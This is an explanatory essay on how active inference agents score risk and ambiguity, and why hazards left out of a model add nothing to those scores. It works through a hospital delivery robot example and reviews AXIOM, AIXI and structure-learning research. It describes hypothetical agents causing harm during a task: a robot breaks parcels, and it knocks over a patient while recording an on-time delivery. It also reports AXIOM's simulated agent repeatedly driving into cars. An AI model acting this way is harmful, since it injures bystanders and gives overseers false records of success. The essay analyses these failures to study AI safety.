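# Model misspecification and unknown unknowns in active inference and robust control

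## How an active inference agent scores risk and ambiguity

Active inference is a theory of perception, learning and decision-making. It began in theoretical neuroscience, largely in the work of Karl Friston at University College London, and roboticists and machine-learning researchers have since built agents based on it. An active inference agent, whether animal or machine, has a probabilistic model of its surroundings. It uses the model to infer the state of those surroundings from what it senses, and to predict what each available course of action would bring. It scores each course by its expected free energy and takes the one with the best score.

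In robust control, a branch of engineering, practitioners start instead by assuming that a controller's model is somewhat wrong, and they look for a controller that works anyway. This problem also matters for active inference because an agent computes its score inside its own model. If the model describes a danger badly or omits it, the score may not reflect the danger. How serious this is depends on what goes into the score.

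### What the model contains

A hospital delivery robot, for example, has to carry a parcel from the pharmacy to a ward and can take a short corridor or a long one.

The robot never senses its whole situation directly. *Model Reduction Through Progressive Latent Space Pruning in Deep Active Inference* gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that cannot know the shape of a room because a large piece of furniture blocks its view. The shape of the room is a hidden state, and what the sensors deliver is an observation, or outcome (the literature uses both words). A generative model connects the two. Its likelihood gives the probability of each observation in each hidden state, and its transitions give the probability of each next state given the present state and action. *Active Inference on Discrete State-Spaces* (Da Costa, Parr and colleagues, 2020) sets out the standard version, which uses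 finite lists of possible states, observations and actions. In this literature, "beliefs" are probability distributions over the items on such lists.

Active inference represents an agent's preferences as a probability distribution over outcomes, whereas most theories of decision attach a reward or utility to each outcome. The outcomes the agent should work towards get high probability. Pezzulo, Cartoni and colleagues (2016), in *Active Inference, epistemic value, and vicarious trial and error*, simulated rats in mazes this way, representing the rat's goal as a high prior probability of finding the reward. For the robot, suppose the designer assigns a probability of 0.90 to a parcel that arrives on time, 0.09 to a late one and 0.01 to a damaged one. The logarithms of these probabilities serve as the utilities.

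### KL divergence and variational free energy

Both free energies rest on one measure of how far a probability distribution Q is from another, P. This is the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence:

D(Q ‖ P) = Σ Q(x) ln( Q(x) / P(x) )

The sum runs over every possibility x. The divergence is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise, and it is measured in nats when the logarithms are natural. The order of the distributions matters because the first one supplies the weights. If the robot predicts 0.60, 0.39 and 0.01 for the three outcomes, the divergence of that prediction from the preferences above is 0.33 nats, while the divergence of the preferences from the prediction is 0.23 nats.

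Variational free energy deals with observations that the agent already has. The surprise of an observation is the negative logarithm of its probability under the generative model, so a damaged parcel to which the model gave a chance of 0.01 carries 4.6 nats of surprise. The probability itself, averaged over everything the model leaves uncertain, is the model evidence. Computing it exactly means summing over every history of hidden states that could have led to the observation, which is hopeless in a model of any size. The agent therefore works with an approximate distribution Q(s) over the hidden states and computes

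F = Σ Q(s) ( ln Q(s) − ln P(o, s) )

which needs only Q and the model. A little algebra shows that F equals the surprise plus the divergence of Q(s) from the exact Bayesian answer, P(s | o). A divergence is never negative, so F is always at least as large as the surprise: it is a computable upper bound. When the agent adjusts Q to bring F down, Q moves closer to the exact answer, and in active inference that adjustment is what perception consists of.

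### Expected free energy

For the future there are no observations yet, so the agent has to use predicted ones. A policy, π, is a sequence of actions. Writing C(o) for the preferences and H for entropy (the average surprise of a distribution, so a measure of its spread), the expected free energy of a policy at one future moment is

G(π) = D( Q(o | π) ‖ C(o) ) + Σ Q(s | π) H( P(o | s) )

The first term is risk, and the second is ambiguity. Lower is better for both.

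Risk is the divergence between the outcomes the agent predicts and the outcomes it prefers. A traveller who needs to reach the airport by nine faces high risk if she takes a bus that she expects to arrive at ten. Ambiguity is the spread of observations the agent would expect even if it knew the hidden state. Da Costa and colleagues illustrate it with switching on a light in the dark. In a dim room, a coat on a chair may look like a coat, a person or an indistinct shape. With the light on it looks like a coat, so minimising ambiguity favours switching on the light.

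As an example of the arithmetic, suppose each of the robot's two corridors is a single hidden state in its model, so the only uncertainty left is how the trip turns out.

| | On time | Late | Damaged | Risk | Ambiguity | Expected free energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 | | | |
| Prediction, short corridor | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| Prediction, long corridor | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.72 | 1.05 |

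Da Costa and colleagues turn such scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of minus each score and normalising. This gives the short corridor a probability of 69% and the long one 31%. The agent then performs the most probable action, so the robot takes the short corridor.

Unlike a utility, the risk term penalizes overshooting the preferences as well as falling short of them. A corridor that guaranteed punctual delivery would have a risk of 0.11, compared with 0.02 for the short corridor. It would still score best overall, because a guaranteed outcome has no ambiguity.

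The formula so far treats the model's probabilities as settled. Usually the agent is still learning them, which adds a third term. Nuijten and de Vries (2026), in *Sophisticated Policies from Epistemic Priors*, give the current form as risk plus ambiguity minus novelty. Novelty is the expected information gain about the model's parameters, or how much the agent expects its beliefs about them to change after it sees what happens. Because novelty is subtracted, the agent favours policies that offer more of it. In the standard scheme, the agent learns by counting how often each observation has accompanied each state. *An Active Inference Model of the Optimism Bias* explains that novelty shrinks as these counts grow. If the robot has made a thousand trips down one corridor and three down the other, novelty favours the second. *Active inference for action-unaware agents* (2025) splits novelty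 into what the agent can learn about the likelihood and what it can learn about the transitions.

An experiment with 25 people illustrates the difference between learning a state and learning a parameter. In *The neural correlates of novelty and variability in human decision-making*, participants gathered apples in an imaginary forest. The left path always gave six apples. The right path gave between zero and twelve, averaging 9.6 in a good context and 2.4 in a bad one, and the context alternated at random. For one apple, a ranger would reveal the current context, which is a hidden state. Walking the right path taught participants how many apples each context tends to give, and those quantities are parameters. Most participants paid the ranger. Those who went without the ranger's information divided about evenly between the paths, which have the same average, and showed no aversion to the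 more variable one. An active inference model fitted the choices better than two fairly basic reinforcement learning models did.

The score also depends on what kinds of plan the agent can represent. Nuijten and de Vries describe a choice between a short route, on which an obstacle blocks either the left or the right passage, and a safe route that carries a penalty. A planner that scores fixed sequences compares "enter, then left" with "enter, then right", and each may end at the obstacle. With the same model and preferences, a planner that can represent "enter, then take whichever passage is open" gives the short route a much better score.

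### Risk over states or over outcomes

The formula above compares predicted outcomes with preferred outcomes. Many papers instead compare the hidden states, or situations, that the agent predicts with those it prefers. Da Costa and colleagues move from one version to the other by assuming that the difference between them is close to zero. *Reframing the Expected Free Energy* (Champion, Bowman and colleagues, 2024) examined this step and found that the choice of version has consequences.

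If the preferences use the same likelihood as the model, risk over states plus ambiguity is an upper bound on risk over outcomes plus ambiguity. Champion and colleagues know of a derivation from first principles only for the states version. The outcomes version, from which all the usual formulas follow, is so far justified by its intuitive appeal. It also allows preferences over outcomes that no preferences over states can match. In their example, which has two hidden states and two observations, the first observation appears 60% of the time in one state and 40% of the time in the other, and the designer asks for it 80% of the time. No mixture of the two states can produce it more than 60% of the time, and solving for the matching preferences over states gives "probabilities" of 2 and −1. A designer who specifies preferences over outcomes therefore has to check them against the likelihood,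 or give up the formal link between the two versions.

Da Costa and colleagues recommend defining preferences over outcomes rather than states when the model is not yet known or its list of states is still changing. A preference over states requires those states to be on the list already, whereas an agent can keep a preference against an outcome such as damaged parcels while it revises its account of what damages them.

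### Whose probabilities these are

So far we have discussed the generative model, not the generative process, which is the world that actually produces the observations. *Active inference for action-unaware agents* defines the two separately and points out that they generally differ. Hidden states belong to the model, and Da Costa and colleagues note that they may or may not correspond to anything outside it. In *The phantastic organ*, Friston and Parr (2026) give the example of an observer who explains a sensory impression as a howling dog. The explanation accounts for the impression, but the real cause was a cat.

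Champion and colleagues are unusually explicit about where the predictions in expected free energy come from. They assemble a "forecast" from the model's likelihood, the model's transitions and the agent's current beliefs about the present state. Apply that to each term:

- Risk compares the forecast with preferences that somebody wrote down.
- Ambiguity averages the noise in the model's own likelihood over the states in the forecast.
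- Novelty is the change that the agent expects in its own beliefs, computed on the assumption that observations will arrive as forecast.

None of the three terms uses a probability from the generative process. The process affects the calculation later, through the observations that the agent collects and feeds back into variational free energy. Anyone who claims that these terms make an agent safe has to account for the fact that they are computed before those observations arrive.

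Feedback of this kind can work very well. *Active inference for action-unaware agents* put two types of simulated agent, ten of each, in a T-shaped maze without telling them where their movements would take them. One type knew which actions it had already taken, and the other had to infer them. All ten agents of the first type failed in the first six episodes, but from episode 33 on they reached the goal almost every time. The second type became reliable from episode 36, with a few more mistakes overall. Both types learned the parts of the transition probabilities that mattered for the task. But those probabilities were all they had to learn, because the designers had given them the correct list of places and a correct account of how places produce observations.

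### Two meanings of "ambiguity"

"Ambiguity" has a different meaning in economics and control theory than in active inference, which causes confusion when work draws on both literatures. In active inference, ambiguity is expected observation noise, and the agent has a definite number for it. In economics, ambiguity means not knowing which probabilities apply, also called Knightian uncertainty after the economist Frank Knight. The "ambiguity sets" of robust control are named after the economists' sense.

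Ambiguity means different things in active inference and in economics. A coin known to be fair has 0.69 nats of ambiguity in the active inference sense, the maximum for two outcomes, but none in the economists' sense, because the odds are known exactly. A trick coin with either two heads or two tails, and no information about which, is clearly ambiguous to an economist. Its ambiguity in active inference is zero, because the toss is certain given the hidden state (which coin it is). The active inference agent must still assign a probability to each version of the coin, and that guess goes into its forecast and therefore into risk.

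"Risk" also has a different meaning in economics, where it refers only to gambles with known odds. This is closer to what active inference calls ambiguity than to what it calls risk.

### Four ways for a model to be wrong

A model is misspecified when no setting of its parameters reproduces the generative process. An unknown unknown is a possibility that the model does not represent at all. An event can be rare and surprising without being an unknown unknown. For example, the simulated rats of Pezzulo and colleagues had a model that assigned a small probability to the reward moving between trials, so the model could already represent the change when it happened.

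The two conditions overlap but are not the same. Suppose the robot's model has no state for a wet floor. If the floor is wet on random trips, a single average breakage rate can reproduce the results, so the model is missing a possibility but is not misspecified. If the cleaners wash the floor every Friday, no single rate can reproduce them, and the model is also misspecified.

Friston and Parr divide the unknowns of a model into states, precision (the confidence that the agent places in its estimates and its data), parameters, and structure. Errors sort themselves along similar lines, with one more for the list of observations:

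1. A wrong parameter. The model has the right variables and a wrong number, such as a 1% chance of damage where the true figure is 5%. Enough trips can correct it, much as the agents in the T-shaped maze learned where their movements led.
2. An overconfident noise level. The model treats observations as more reliable than they are. The robot's range sensor might misread glass doors one time in twenty while the model allows for one time in a thousand. This lowers the ambiguity term directly. It also distorts learning, because precision governs how strongly each new observation moves the agent's estimates. If the designer has fixed the noise level, the model is misspecified although no possibility is missing from it.
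3. A missing state or cause. The wet floor is the example. The robot can observe the broken parcels, but its model has nothing to attribute them to except the corridor or bad luck.
4. A missing outcome. The robot's list of outcomes contains on time, late and damaged. Suppose that it knocks over a patient on the way and the parcel reaches the ward intact at the promised minute. The robot records a delivery on time.

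## Why a hazard missing from the model costs nothing

Suppose nobody who worked on the delivery robot thought about breakages. Its model now has only two outcomes, on time and late. The robot's observations always reveal which has happened, so the ambiguity term is zero and expected free energy equals risk. The designer's preferences are 0.9 for on time and 0.1 for late. The model predicts on-time and late probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05 for the short corridor, and 0.6 and 0.4 for the long one.

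Short corridor: 0.95 ln(0.95/0.9) + 0.05 ln(0.05/0.1) ≈ 0.017 nats

Long corridor: 0.6 ln(0.6/0.9) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.1) ≈ 0.311 nats

The robot therefore goes short.

In fact one parcel in five breaks in the short corridor, perhaps because of a bad join in the floor. Someone who knew this would add damage to the list of outcomes, give it a preference of 0.001 and correct the forecast.

| | On time | Late | Damaged | Expected free energy |
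|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences, damage omitted | 0.9 | 0.1 | | |
| Short corridor | 0.95 | 0.05 | | 0.017 |
| Long corridor | 0.6 | 0.4 | | 0.311 |
| Preferences, damage included | 0.899 | 0.1 | 0.001 | |
| Short corridor | 0.76 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.895 |
| Long corridor | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.312 |

The choice reverses. The damage term, 0.20 ln(0.20/0.001), alone adds 1.06 nats. A breakage rate of about 8.5% would have been enough to reverse the choice.

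A strong preference against damage would not have helped the original robot. Each outcome contributes its predicted probability times a logarithm, and this product goes to zero as the predicted probability does. If the designer sets the preference for damage to 0.001 but leaves the forecast at 0.95, 0.05 and 0, the short corridor scores 0.018 nats, and cutting the preference to one in a million does not raise that score.

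Experience may not help either. Of the parcels that survive the short corridor, 95% arrive on time (0.76 out of 0.80). If broken parcels are on time equally often, the robot records 95% punctual deliveries, exactly as its model predicts. According to *A coalgebraic perspective on predictive processing* (2025), an agent with a wrong model cannot reduce its free energy to a satisfactory level, which signals that it should choose or build a better model. But that account assumes that the model and the world share one list of possible observations. The robot's list does not include damage, so its variational free energy is satisfactory even though its model is wrong. A robot that could record breakages would get the signal, but only after some parcels had broken.

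### An overconfident sensor model

The ambiguity term, which penalizes unreliable observations, can likewise nearly vanish where the model is most wrong about them. Suppose the glass doors that the range sensor misreads are in the short corridor. With the model's error rate of one in a thousand, the corridor's ambiguity term is about 0.008 nats. With the true rate of one in twenty, it would be 0.20.

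Cooper and Velasquez (2026), in *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs*, measured how this kind of overconfidence affects performance. Their simulated agents can run tests, each with a penalty, before committing to an answer. They score each test by its penalty minus the information they expect from it, which is another standard way to write expected free energy. The Diagnosis task has four possible conditions and two tests, each right 80% of the time. A correct diagnosis earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 50. Agents whose model had the correct accuracy succeeded in 97.4% of episodes. When the accuracy in the model was 85% or 90%, agents committed on too little evidence and success fell to about 89%. Slight underconfidence did no harm, but agents with a modelled accuracy of 65% did as badly as the overconfident ones.

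In the Tiger task, a tiger waits behind one of two doors, and the agent can listen before it opens one. Opening the wrong door loses 100 points. Overconfidence lowered success from 99.6% to about 97%, so the failure rate rose at least sevenfold. The agent failed more often because it underestimated its chance of error. After two matching reports, an agent that assumes its hearing is 95% accurate calculates a 0.3% chance of error, but at the true accuracy of 85% the chance is 3%.

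Cooper and Velasquez suggest that the drive for information partly protects an overconfident agent, because it keeps the agent testing. Their comparison gives this little support. A planner without that drive, and with the same inflated accuracy of 90%, scored 87.9% on Diagnosis, compared with 89.0% for the active inference agent. With a correct model, the active inference agent had led by more than eight points. They conclude that approximate models are good enough only if they do not systematically overestimate how informative the sensors are, which is the error both agents make here.

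### Why novelty does not repair this

Novelty is the only term that deals with uncertainty in the model itself, but it does not supply the missing caution because it covers only parameters that the model already has. The original robot has a parameter for how often the short corridor makes it late, but none for how often parcels break there. It therefore expects to gain no information about breakages, however many trips it has made.

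Expected information gain also works against caution, because it is subtracted from risk and a lower score is better. Suppose the robot has never used the short corridor and starts with a flat prior on its punctuality, so it predicts an even chance of arriving on time. Risk is then 0.511 nats. The expected information gain from one trip is 0.193 nats, which lowers the score by more than a third to 0.318, almost level with the familiar long corridor at 0.311. If the robot tries the short corridor and arrives on time, that corridor's next score is 0.065, and the robot prefers it by a wide margin.

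This pull can be very useful when mistakes do little harm. *Parameter Learning in Active Inference via Variational Message Passing* (Waldeck, 2026) tested it in two grid mazes. In one, a four-step route to the goal ran through fog, where observations were unreliable, and an eight-step route ran along a clear row. The agent started without knowing how observations related to places. At first every cell was equally novel, so it walked into the fog. Once it learned that observations there were noisy, the ambiguity term made it switch to the clear row, and from about the thirtieth episode it reached the goal every time. A planner that used only preferences kept taking the foggy route and reached the goal in about 81 of 100 episodes.

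The agent explored because of the novelty terms. When Waldeck removed them and kept ambiguity, every unvisited cell looked maximally ambiguous, and the agent spent all 500 episodes bumping into the wall beside the start. Ambiguity alone is therefore no substitute for sensible caution, because it penalised the whole unexplored maze, including the safe route.

In the other maze, the agent could take a gamble that paid off about half the time or a detour through doors whose effects it had not learned. The novelty term led the agent to take the detour in the first episode, and it reached the goal in all 300 episodes. The preference-only planner took the gamble every time and reached the goal in 146. But Waldeck had designed the detour to be safe. If the hazard had been behind the unfamiliar doors, the novelty term would have led the agent to it. Waldeck acknowledges this, and lists among the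 conditions for the method's advantage that "exploration must be survivable" and that the unknown region must be small.

### The argument

Stated as premises and a conclusion, the argument is this:

1. The agent ranks policies by expected free energy and by nothing else.
2. Apart from the preferences, every quantity in expected free energy comes from the generative model and the agent's current beliefs within it.
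3. A hazard that the model omits has no probability there, and a hazard that the model understates has too small a probability.
4. Therefore exposure to an omitted hazard adds nothing to a policy's score, and exposure to an understated hazard adds too little.

This does not imply that the agent will choose the dangerous policy. If the bad join in the floor also slowed the robot down, the robot might avoid the short corridor because of the delay rather than the danger. The argument also does not cover what happens after a surprise, when some agents can add new states to their models. Premise 1 describes a design decision, which a designer could make differently.

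Some of the theory's developers have claimed more for it than this allows. In *Active Inference as a Model of Agency*, Da Costa, Zhao and colleagues (2024) recommend active inference for settings such as robot-assisted surgery, arguing that its risk aversion steers agents away from catastrophe. They illustrate this with a T-shaped maze in which one top arm pays $1000 per step, the other takes $1000 per step, and a cue in the bottom arm reveals which is which. With two moves, an active inference agent visits the cue first and then collects $1000 for certain. An agent that maximises reward plus information gain is indifferent between visiting the cue and gambling immediately on a top arm, which ends with $2000 or nothing.

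That difference in behaviour is real, but it concerns a loss that the model includes with the correct size and probability. If the loss is zero in the model but remains in the maze, a top arm becomes the active inference agent's best first move.

### Ordinary planners have the same gap

A planner that maximises expected utility makes the same mistake as the active inference robot, and the same correction fixes it. Suppose its utilities are the logarithms of the robot's preferences. Under the two-outcome model, it values the short corridor at −0.22 and the long one at −0.98, so it chooses the short corridor. When the model includes damage, the values are −1.55 and −0.98, so it switches to the long one.

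Economists have made this complaint about decision theory in general. In *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2020) note that formal treatments often follow the statistician Abraham Wald in assuming that the decision maker's set of models includes the correct one. Many studies of people with wrong models still treat those people as conventional expected-utility maximisers, whose preferences make no allowance for the model being wrong. In AI planning, Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, assume that every model of a complex setting is incomplete, and attribute agents' unexpected and undesirable effects to this. Active inference is perhaps worse off only in that its terms "risk" and "ambiguity" make it easy to assume that the score already accounts for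 what the model leaves out.

### Would a broad enough prior remove the gap?

A Bayesian would reply that the robot should have a prior over many models instead of just one, including some in which corridors break parcels. Every hazard would then have some probability, and therefore some expected cost.

This works in part, for hazards that somebody has put on the list, but the weight each hazard gets also matters. Suppose the robot's prior is split between the original model of the short corridor and a model with 20% breakages. The robot's forecast is the weighted average of the two, and it keeps taking the short corridor until the second model has about 42% of the weight. A prior spread over thousands of hazards will rarely give that much to the real one. If it gives that much to all of them together, the robot has a reason to avoid every corridor. The broad prior does help the robot learn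 fast, since the first broken parcel rules out the original model completely, but it does not protect that first parcel.

AIXI, an idealised agent that Marcus Hutter defined in 2000, has a far broader prior than any robot could use. It gives some probability to every computable environment and maximises expected reward. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) showed that even this breadth guarantees little about how the agent behaves. The paper's "dogmatic prior" contains every computable environment but puts most of its weight on one that behaves normally while the agent follows some fixed policy, and gives no reward ever again once the agent departs from it. While the agent follows the policy, it observes the same things it would if the threat were absent, so it never gets evidence against the threat. It departs only if the policy's expected future reward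 is already close to zero. A robot with a prior like this about the long corridor would keep taking the short one, even if some parcels broke, as long as enough of them arrived intact.

Leike and Hutter attribute the problem to a lack of exploration. AIXI generally doesn't learn the value of actions it never takes, so the bias in its prior can last indefinitely. More exploration helps, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling as one way to get it. In Thompson sampling, an agent draws a model at random according to its probability and acts as if that model were true.

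Exploration has its own risks, though. An agent that is guaranteed to approach optimal behaviour eventually, in any environment in a broad class, has to try everything infinitely often. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) proves that, unless such an agent can count on near-maximal reward forever, every conceivable event, including its own destruction, eventually either happens or becomes unreachable. An active inference agent explores less, because its novelty term fades as its counts grow. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to it, but it also has no guarantee of approaching optimal behaviour.

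Real agents may also be unable to have a prior that includes the truth. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, argue that an agent inside its world must be smaller than the world, and so cannot hold an accurate, detailed model of it. Its hypotheses then leave out the true world, and guarantees that require the truth to be among them no longer apply. Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, formalize a similar idea by treating the agent as a program running inside a universe like Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that all follow one local rule. They prove that such an agent faces an environment with infinitely many states, whatever its own capacity. On this view, a bigger computer reduces the agent's limits but does not remove them.

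Even AIXI has a version of the problem. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) note that AIXI is harder to compute than any environment in its own prior, so a history that includes its actions falls outside what the prior covers. They proved that the predictions of a variant that models actions and observations jointly can fail in a trivial world where each reward copies the preceding action. The proof lets an adversary choose the actions, and Wyeth and Hutter do not know whether the agent would ever produce such a sequence itself. Another extension uses a reflective oracle to include the agent in its own prior, but it still assumes unlimited computing power.

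These results about size show that an agent must leave something out, but not that it must leave out something dangerous. The robot does not need a model of every floor tile, because one breakage rate for each corridor would have been enough. *A coalgebraic perspective on predictive processing* makes the general point that a model can be much simpler than the world and still generate the same observations over time. But somebody has to choose the simple model, and the robot's designer left out breakages without noticing. Broadening the prior to cover more patterns of punctual and late arrivals would still not have included breakages.

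## The view that a model which revises itself supplies enough caution

The delivery robot broke parcels because its designer left breakages out of the model. Many researchers in active inference would reply that an agent should be able to revise the model its designer gave it, just as a child learns what can break without being given a list. If the agent can add causes when something unexpected happens and drop the ones it doesn't need, its model should come to include the dangers that matter, so that risk and ambiguity can work as intended.

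### The safety case

*Active Inference as a Model of Agency* calls active inference "a recipe for safe algorithmic decision-making". Besides risk aversion, the recipe relies on having everything that drives the agent in one explicit model. A user can write goals and commitments into that model directly, and when two agents behave differently, the difference must lie in their models, where a person can look for it. But a person can add a missing outcome only after thinking of it. Adding damage to the robot's list of outcomes would take a minute, but the person who wrote the list had not thought of it, and a reader might not either.

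The same paper acknowledges that active inference explains how an agent acts once it has a model, but not what the model should contain. Da Costa, Gavenčiak and colleagues (2024), in *Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents*, propose that the agent work this out through structure learning, in which it infers which hidden variables exist and which of them cause which, as well as their current values. The agent updates its view of the present state after every observation, its parameters after a small batch, and its structure after a larger batch. All three updates use model evidence as the standard. The logarithm of the evidence equals accuracy minus complexity, where complexity is how far the data have moved the agent's beliefs from its prior. A new variable therefore has to improve accuracy by more than it adds in complexity.

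Their proposal for safety builds on this. Other agents are part of the world, so an agent that learns the structure of the world can also learn what other agents want, and then act on it. To illustrate, they sketch Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics in mathematical form, with agents that act cautiously to minimise the ill-being of others, though they don't recommend building this particular design. The idea applies to the hardest of the robot's errors, the missing outcome. When the robot knocked over a patient and recorded a punctual delivery, it had no entry for the patient. It would have had one if it had modelled the patient's well-being and could observe the fall.

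Bo Wen's 2025 paper *A Framework for Inherently Safer AGI through Language-Mediated Active Inference* extends the argument from transparency by proposing that an agent write its beliefs and preferences separately in ordinary language, so that people can read and correct them. Many such agents would work in a hierarchy, with upper levels passing safety constraints to lower ones. The paper proposes experiments but reports none. People would notice a false belief more easily if they could read it, but if the agent lacks a belief, there is no text for them to correct.

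### How a model grows

The simplest method is to give the model spare hidden states that don't represent anything yet. *An Active Inference Approach to Modeling Structure Learning* (Smith, Schwartenbeck and colleagues, 2020) simulates a learner that can use such states when it encounters a new concept. A spare state starts with a flat likelihood, which means it assigns the same probability to every observation. It therefore explains familiar observations poorly, but it can still explain a strange one better than any of the states the model has already learned.

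Suppose the robot's model has one familiar state for the short corridor, which predicts that a parcel will arrive on time, late or damaged with probabilities of 0.95, 0.04 and 0.01. It also has a spare state with a prior probability of 5%, which gives each outcome a probability of one third. After an on-time delivery, the probability that the spare state was responsible falls to about 2%. After a damaged parcel, it rises to 64%. The robot then attributes most of the damage to the spare state, which starts to represent something like "bad floor". If later data don't support the new state, the learner can reset it to a blank.

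An agent can also create a component at the moment it needs one. *AXIOM* (2025) describes an agent of that name, from a team that includes researchers at the company VERSES, which learns to play simple video games. Its model consists of mixtures. A mixture explains each observation as the product of one of several components, each with its own typical values. When an observation y arrives, the agent works out how well each existing component predicts it, as an expected log probability density, and compares the best result with a threshold:

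threshold = ln p₀(y) + ln α

Here p₀(y) is the density that a blank component would assign to the observation, and α sets how readily the model grows. If the best component reaches the threshold, the agent assigns the observation to that component and updates it. Otherwise, the agent creates a new component for the observation, unless it already has the maximum number.

Suppose the robot's trips through the short corridor usually take 100 seconds, with a standard deviation of 5. A blank component is also centred on 100 seconds but has a standard deviation of 50, and α is 0.1. A trip of 110 seconds scores −4.5 under the usual component, above the threshold of −7.2, so the robot treats it as an ordinary trip. A trip of 140 seconds scores −34.5, below the threshold of about −7.5, so the robot creates a new component. It does the same for any trip longer than about 115 seconds.

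Both methods start with an odd observation, so the agent learns about a danger only after it has met some sign of it. Whether that is early enough depends on how much harm comes with the first sign. The oddity must also appear in something the agent records, so neither method would have helped the original robot, which could not observe breakages.

### How a model shrinks

A model that only grew would end up with a separate component for every odd event, and would learn nothing general from any of them. Bayesian model reduction is the usual remedy. The agent first fits a full model to its data. For any simpler version, it can then compute

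evidence for simpler model ÷ evidence for full model = average of ( simpler prior ÷ full prior )

where the average runs over what the agent now believes about the parameters under the full model. A simpler model here means one whose prior rules something out, for instance by setting a rate to zero. The agent never has to fit the simpler models, which is the expensive part, so it can test a great many of them. In *Possible Principles*, Da Costa and colleagues recommend the method warmly, but warn that an agent should use it only after collecting enough data, because otherwise it will overfit.

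Simplifying its model can make an agent more careful as well as less. In one of AXIOM's games, a version of Breakout, the agent loses a point when the ball gets past its paddle. At first it stores each miss as a separate event at a separate spot. After it merges these events, it expects to lose a point wherever the ball gets through, including places where it has never missed. This is perhaps the best argument for reduction as a safety measure, since the agent can apply one bad experience to many similar situations.

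### AXIOM's ten games

AXIOM's model both grows and shrinks as it plays. It learns from the pixels of a game, one frame at a time, using four mixture models:

- The slot model groups pixels into objects by colour and position.
- The identity model groups objects into types by colour and shape, so that what the agent learns about one bomb applies to the next.
- The transition model is a shared library of simple motions, such as falling, sliding and bouncing.
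- The recurrent model records the circumstances in which each motion occurs: where the object is, how fast it is moving, what is nearest to it, what the agent has just done and what reward follows.

The recurrent model is the one that represents dangers. For example, one of its components might link a car touching the player to the loss of a point. All four models use the growth rule above, with limits ranging from 32 objects to 5,000 components in the recurrent model.

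Every 500 frames, the agent tries merging up to 2,000 pairs of components in the recurrent model. It keeps a merge if the model's score for predicting rewards and motions does not fall. The agent computes this score on data it generates from its own model. The check therefore helps prevent merges from erasing dangers the model already represents well, but the test data cannot include a danger the model has not yet learned.

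AXIOM chooses an action by simulating up to 512 plans, each 32 steps long, and scoring them by predicted reward plus a small bonus for information gain. It leaves out the risk term, so its results are evidence about self-revising models but not about the risk aversion that is supposed to go with them.

The experiment compared AXIOM with BBF and DreamerV3, two deep reinforcement learning agents known for learning from little data. Each agent played ten games, with ten runs of 10,000 steps per game. The table gives the average total reward for each agent and for versions of AXIOM without merging and without the information bonus.

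| Game | AXIOM | BBF | DreamerV3 | AXIOM, no merging | AXIOM, no information bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviate | −90 | −90 | −114 | −87 | −71 |
| Bounce | 27 | −1 | 14 | 8 | 8 |
| Cross | −68 | −48 | −27 | −34 | −7 |
| Drive | −49 | −37 | −45 | −67 | −32 |
| Explode | 180 | 101 | 35 | 165 | 190 |
| Fruits | 182 | 86 | 60 | 141 | 200 |
| Gold | 190 | −26 | −21 | 45 | 207 |
| Hunt | 206 | 4 | 6 | 48 | 216 |
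| Impact | 189 | 122 | 168 | 197 | 181 |
| Jump | −55 | −96 | −55 | −45 | −43 |

AXIOM beat both rivals in six games, often by a wide margin, and tied with the better one in two. It came last in Cross and Drive, although the paper describes its results as at least on par everywhere. Merging helped a lot in Gold and Hunt, where the player moves freely around a field and needs to apply what it learned in one place to another. These results are impressive evidence that an agent can quickly build a useful model from very little.

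The results are less reassuring about caution. AXIOM did better without the information bonus in eight of the ten games. *AXIOM* explains that collisions are informative when the agent knows little about them, so the bonus led the agent to repeat the same kind of collision several times. In Cross, the player tries to cross a busy road, gaining a point for reaching the other side and losing one for being hit by a car. With the bonus, AXIOM averaged −68, which means it was hit at least 68 times in a typical run. Without the bonus, it gave up trying to cross after the first few collisions and lost only 7 points.

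Merging made the problem in Cross worse. Once AXIOM had merged its experiences of moving up the road safely into a single familiar component, it had little left to learn from safe movement and the most to learn from the cars. Without merging, it could still learn from each new position on the road, and it lost half as many points. The paper concludes that merging too early can hurt learning and leaves open how merging should be scheduled. A hospital would be more concerned that two mechanisms meant to improve the model together led the agent to move into the cars.

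The researchers also changed the look of the games halfway through, at step 5,000. When they replaced squares with circles and triangles, AXIOM's performance changed little, because its identity model matched the new shapes to existing types. When they changed the colours, performance often dropped and then recovered quickly. AXIOM had classified the recoloured objects as new types and had to learn how they behaved, which is how a self-revising model should respond to something unfamiliar.

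The detailed results are more mixed. In Explode, where a bomber drops bombs for the player to catch, the agent created new types for the recoloured player and the recoloured bomb. But it wrongly matched the bomber, now yellow, to the type it had learned for the player, because the match was close enough to keep surprise below the threshold for adding a new type. The rival agents also coped fairly well. DreamerV3's performance sometimes dipped and then recovered, and BBF's was unaffected by either change, possibly because it had not learned much by step 5,000.

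Neither change introduced a new danger. Hitting a car still lost the agent a point after the researchers repainted it, so the test measures how well the agent recognises familiar objects in new colours. A closer test of the robot's problem would add a new kind of hazard halfway through and count how often it struck before the agent began to avoid it.

### Choosing actions that tell models apart

AXIOM revises its model using whatever observations come its way. An agent could instead seek observations that would show which model is right, as a scientist does when designing an experiment. *Active inference and artificial reasoning* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2025) adds a term for this to expected free energy. Its agent uses Bayesian model reduction to work out how probable each model in a list of candidates is, then subtracts from each action's score the information it expects the action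 to provide about which model is correct. The new term works like novelty, but for whole models rather than single parameters.

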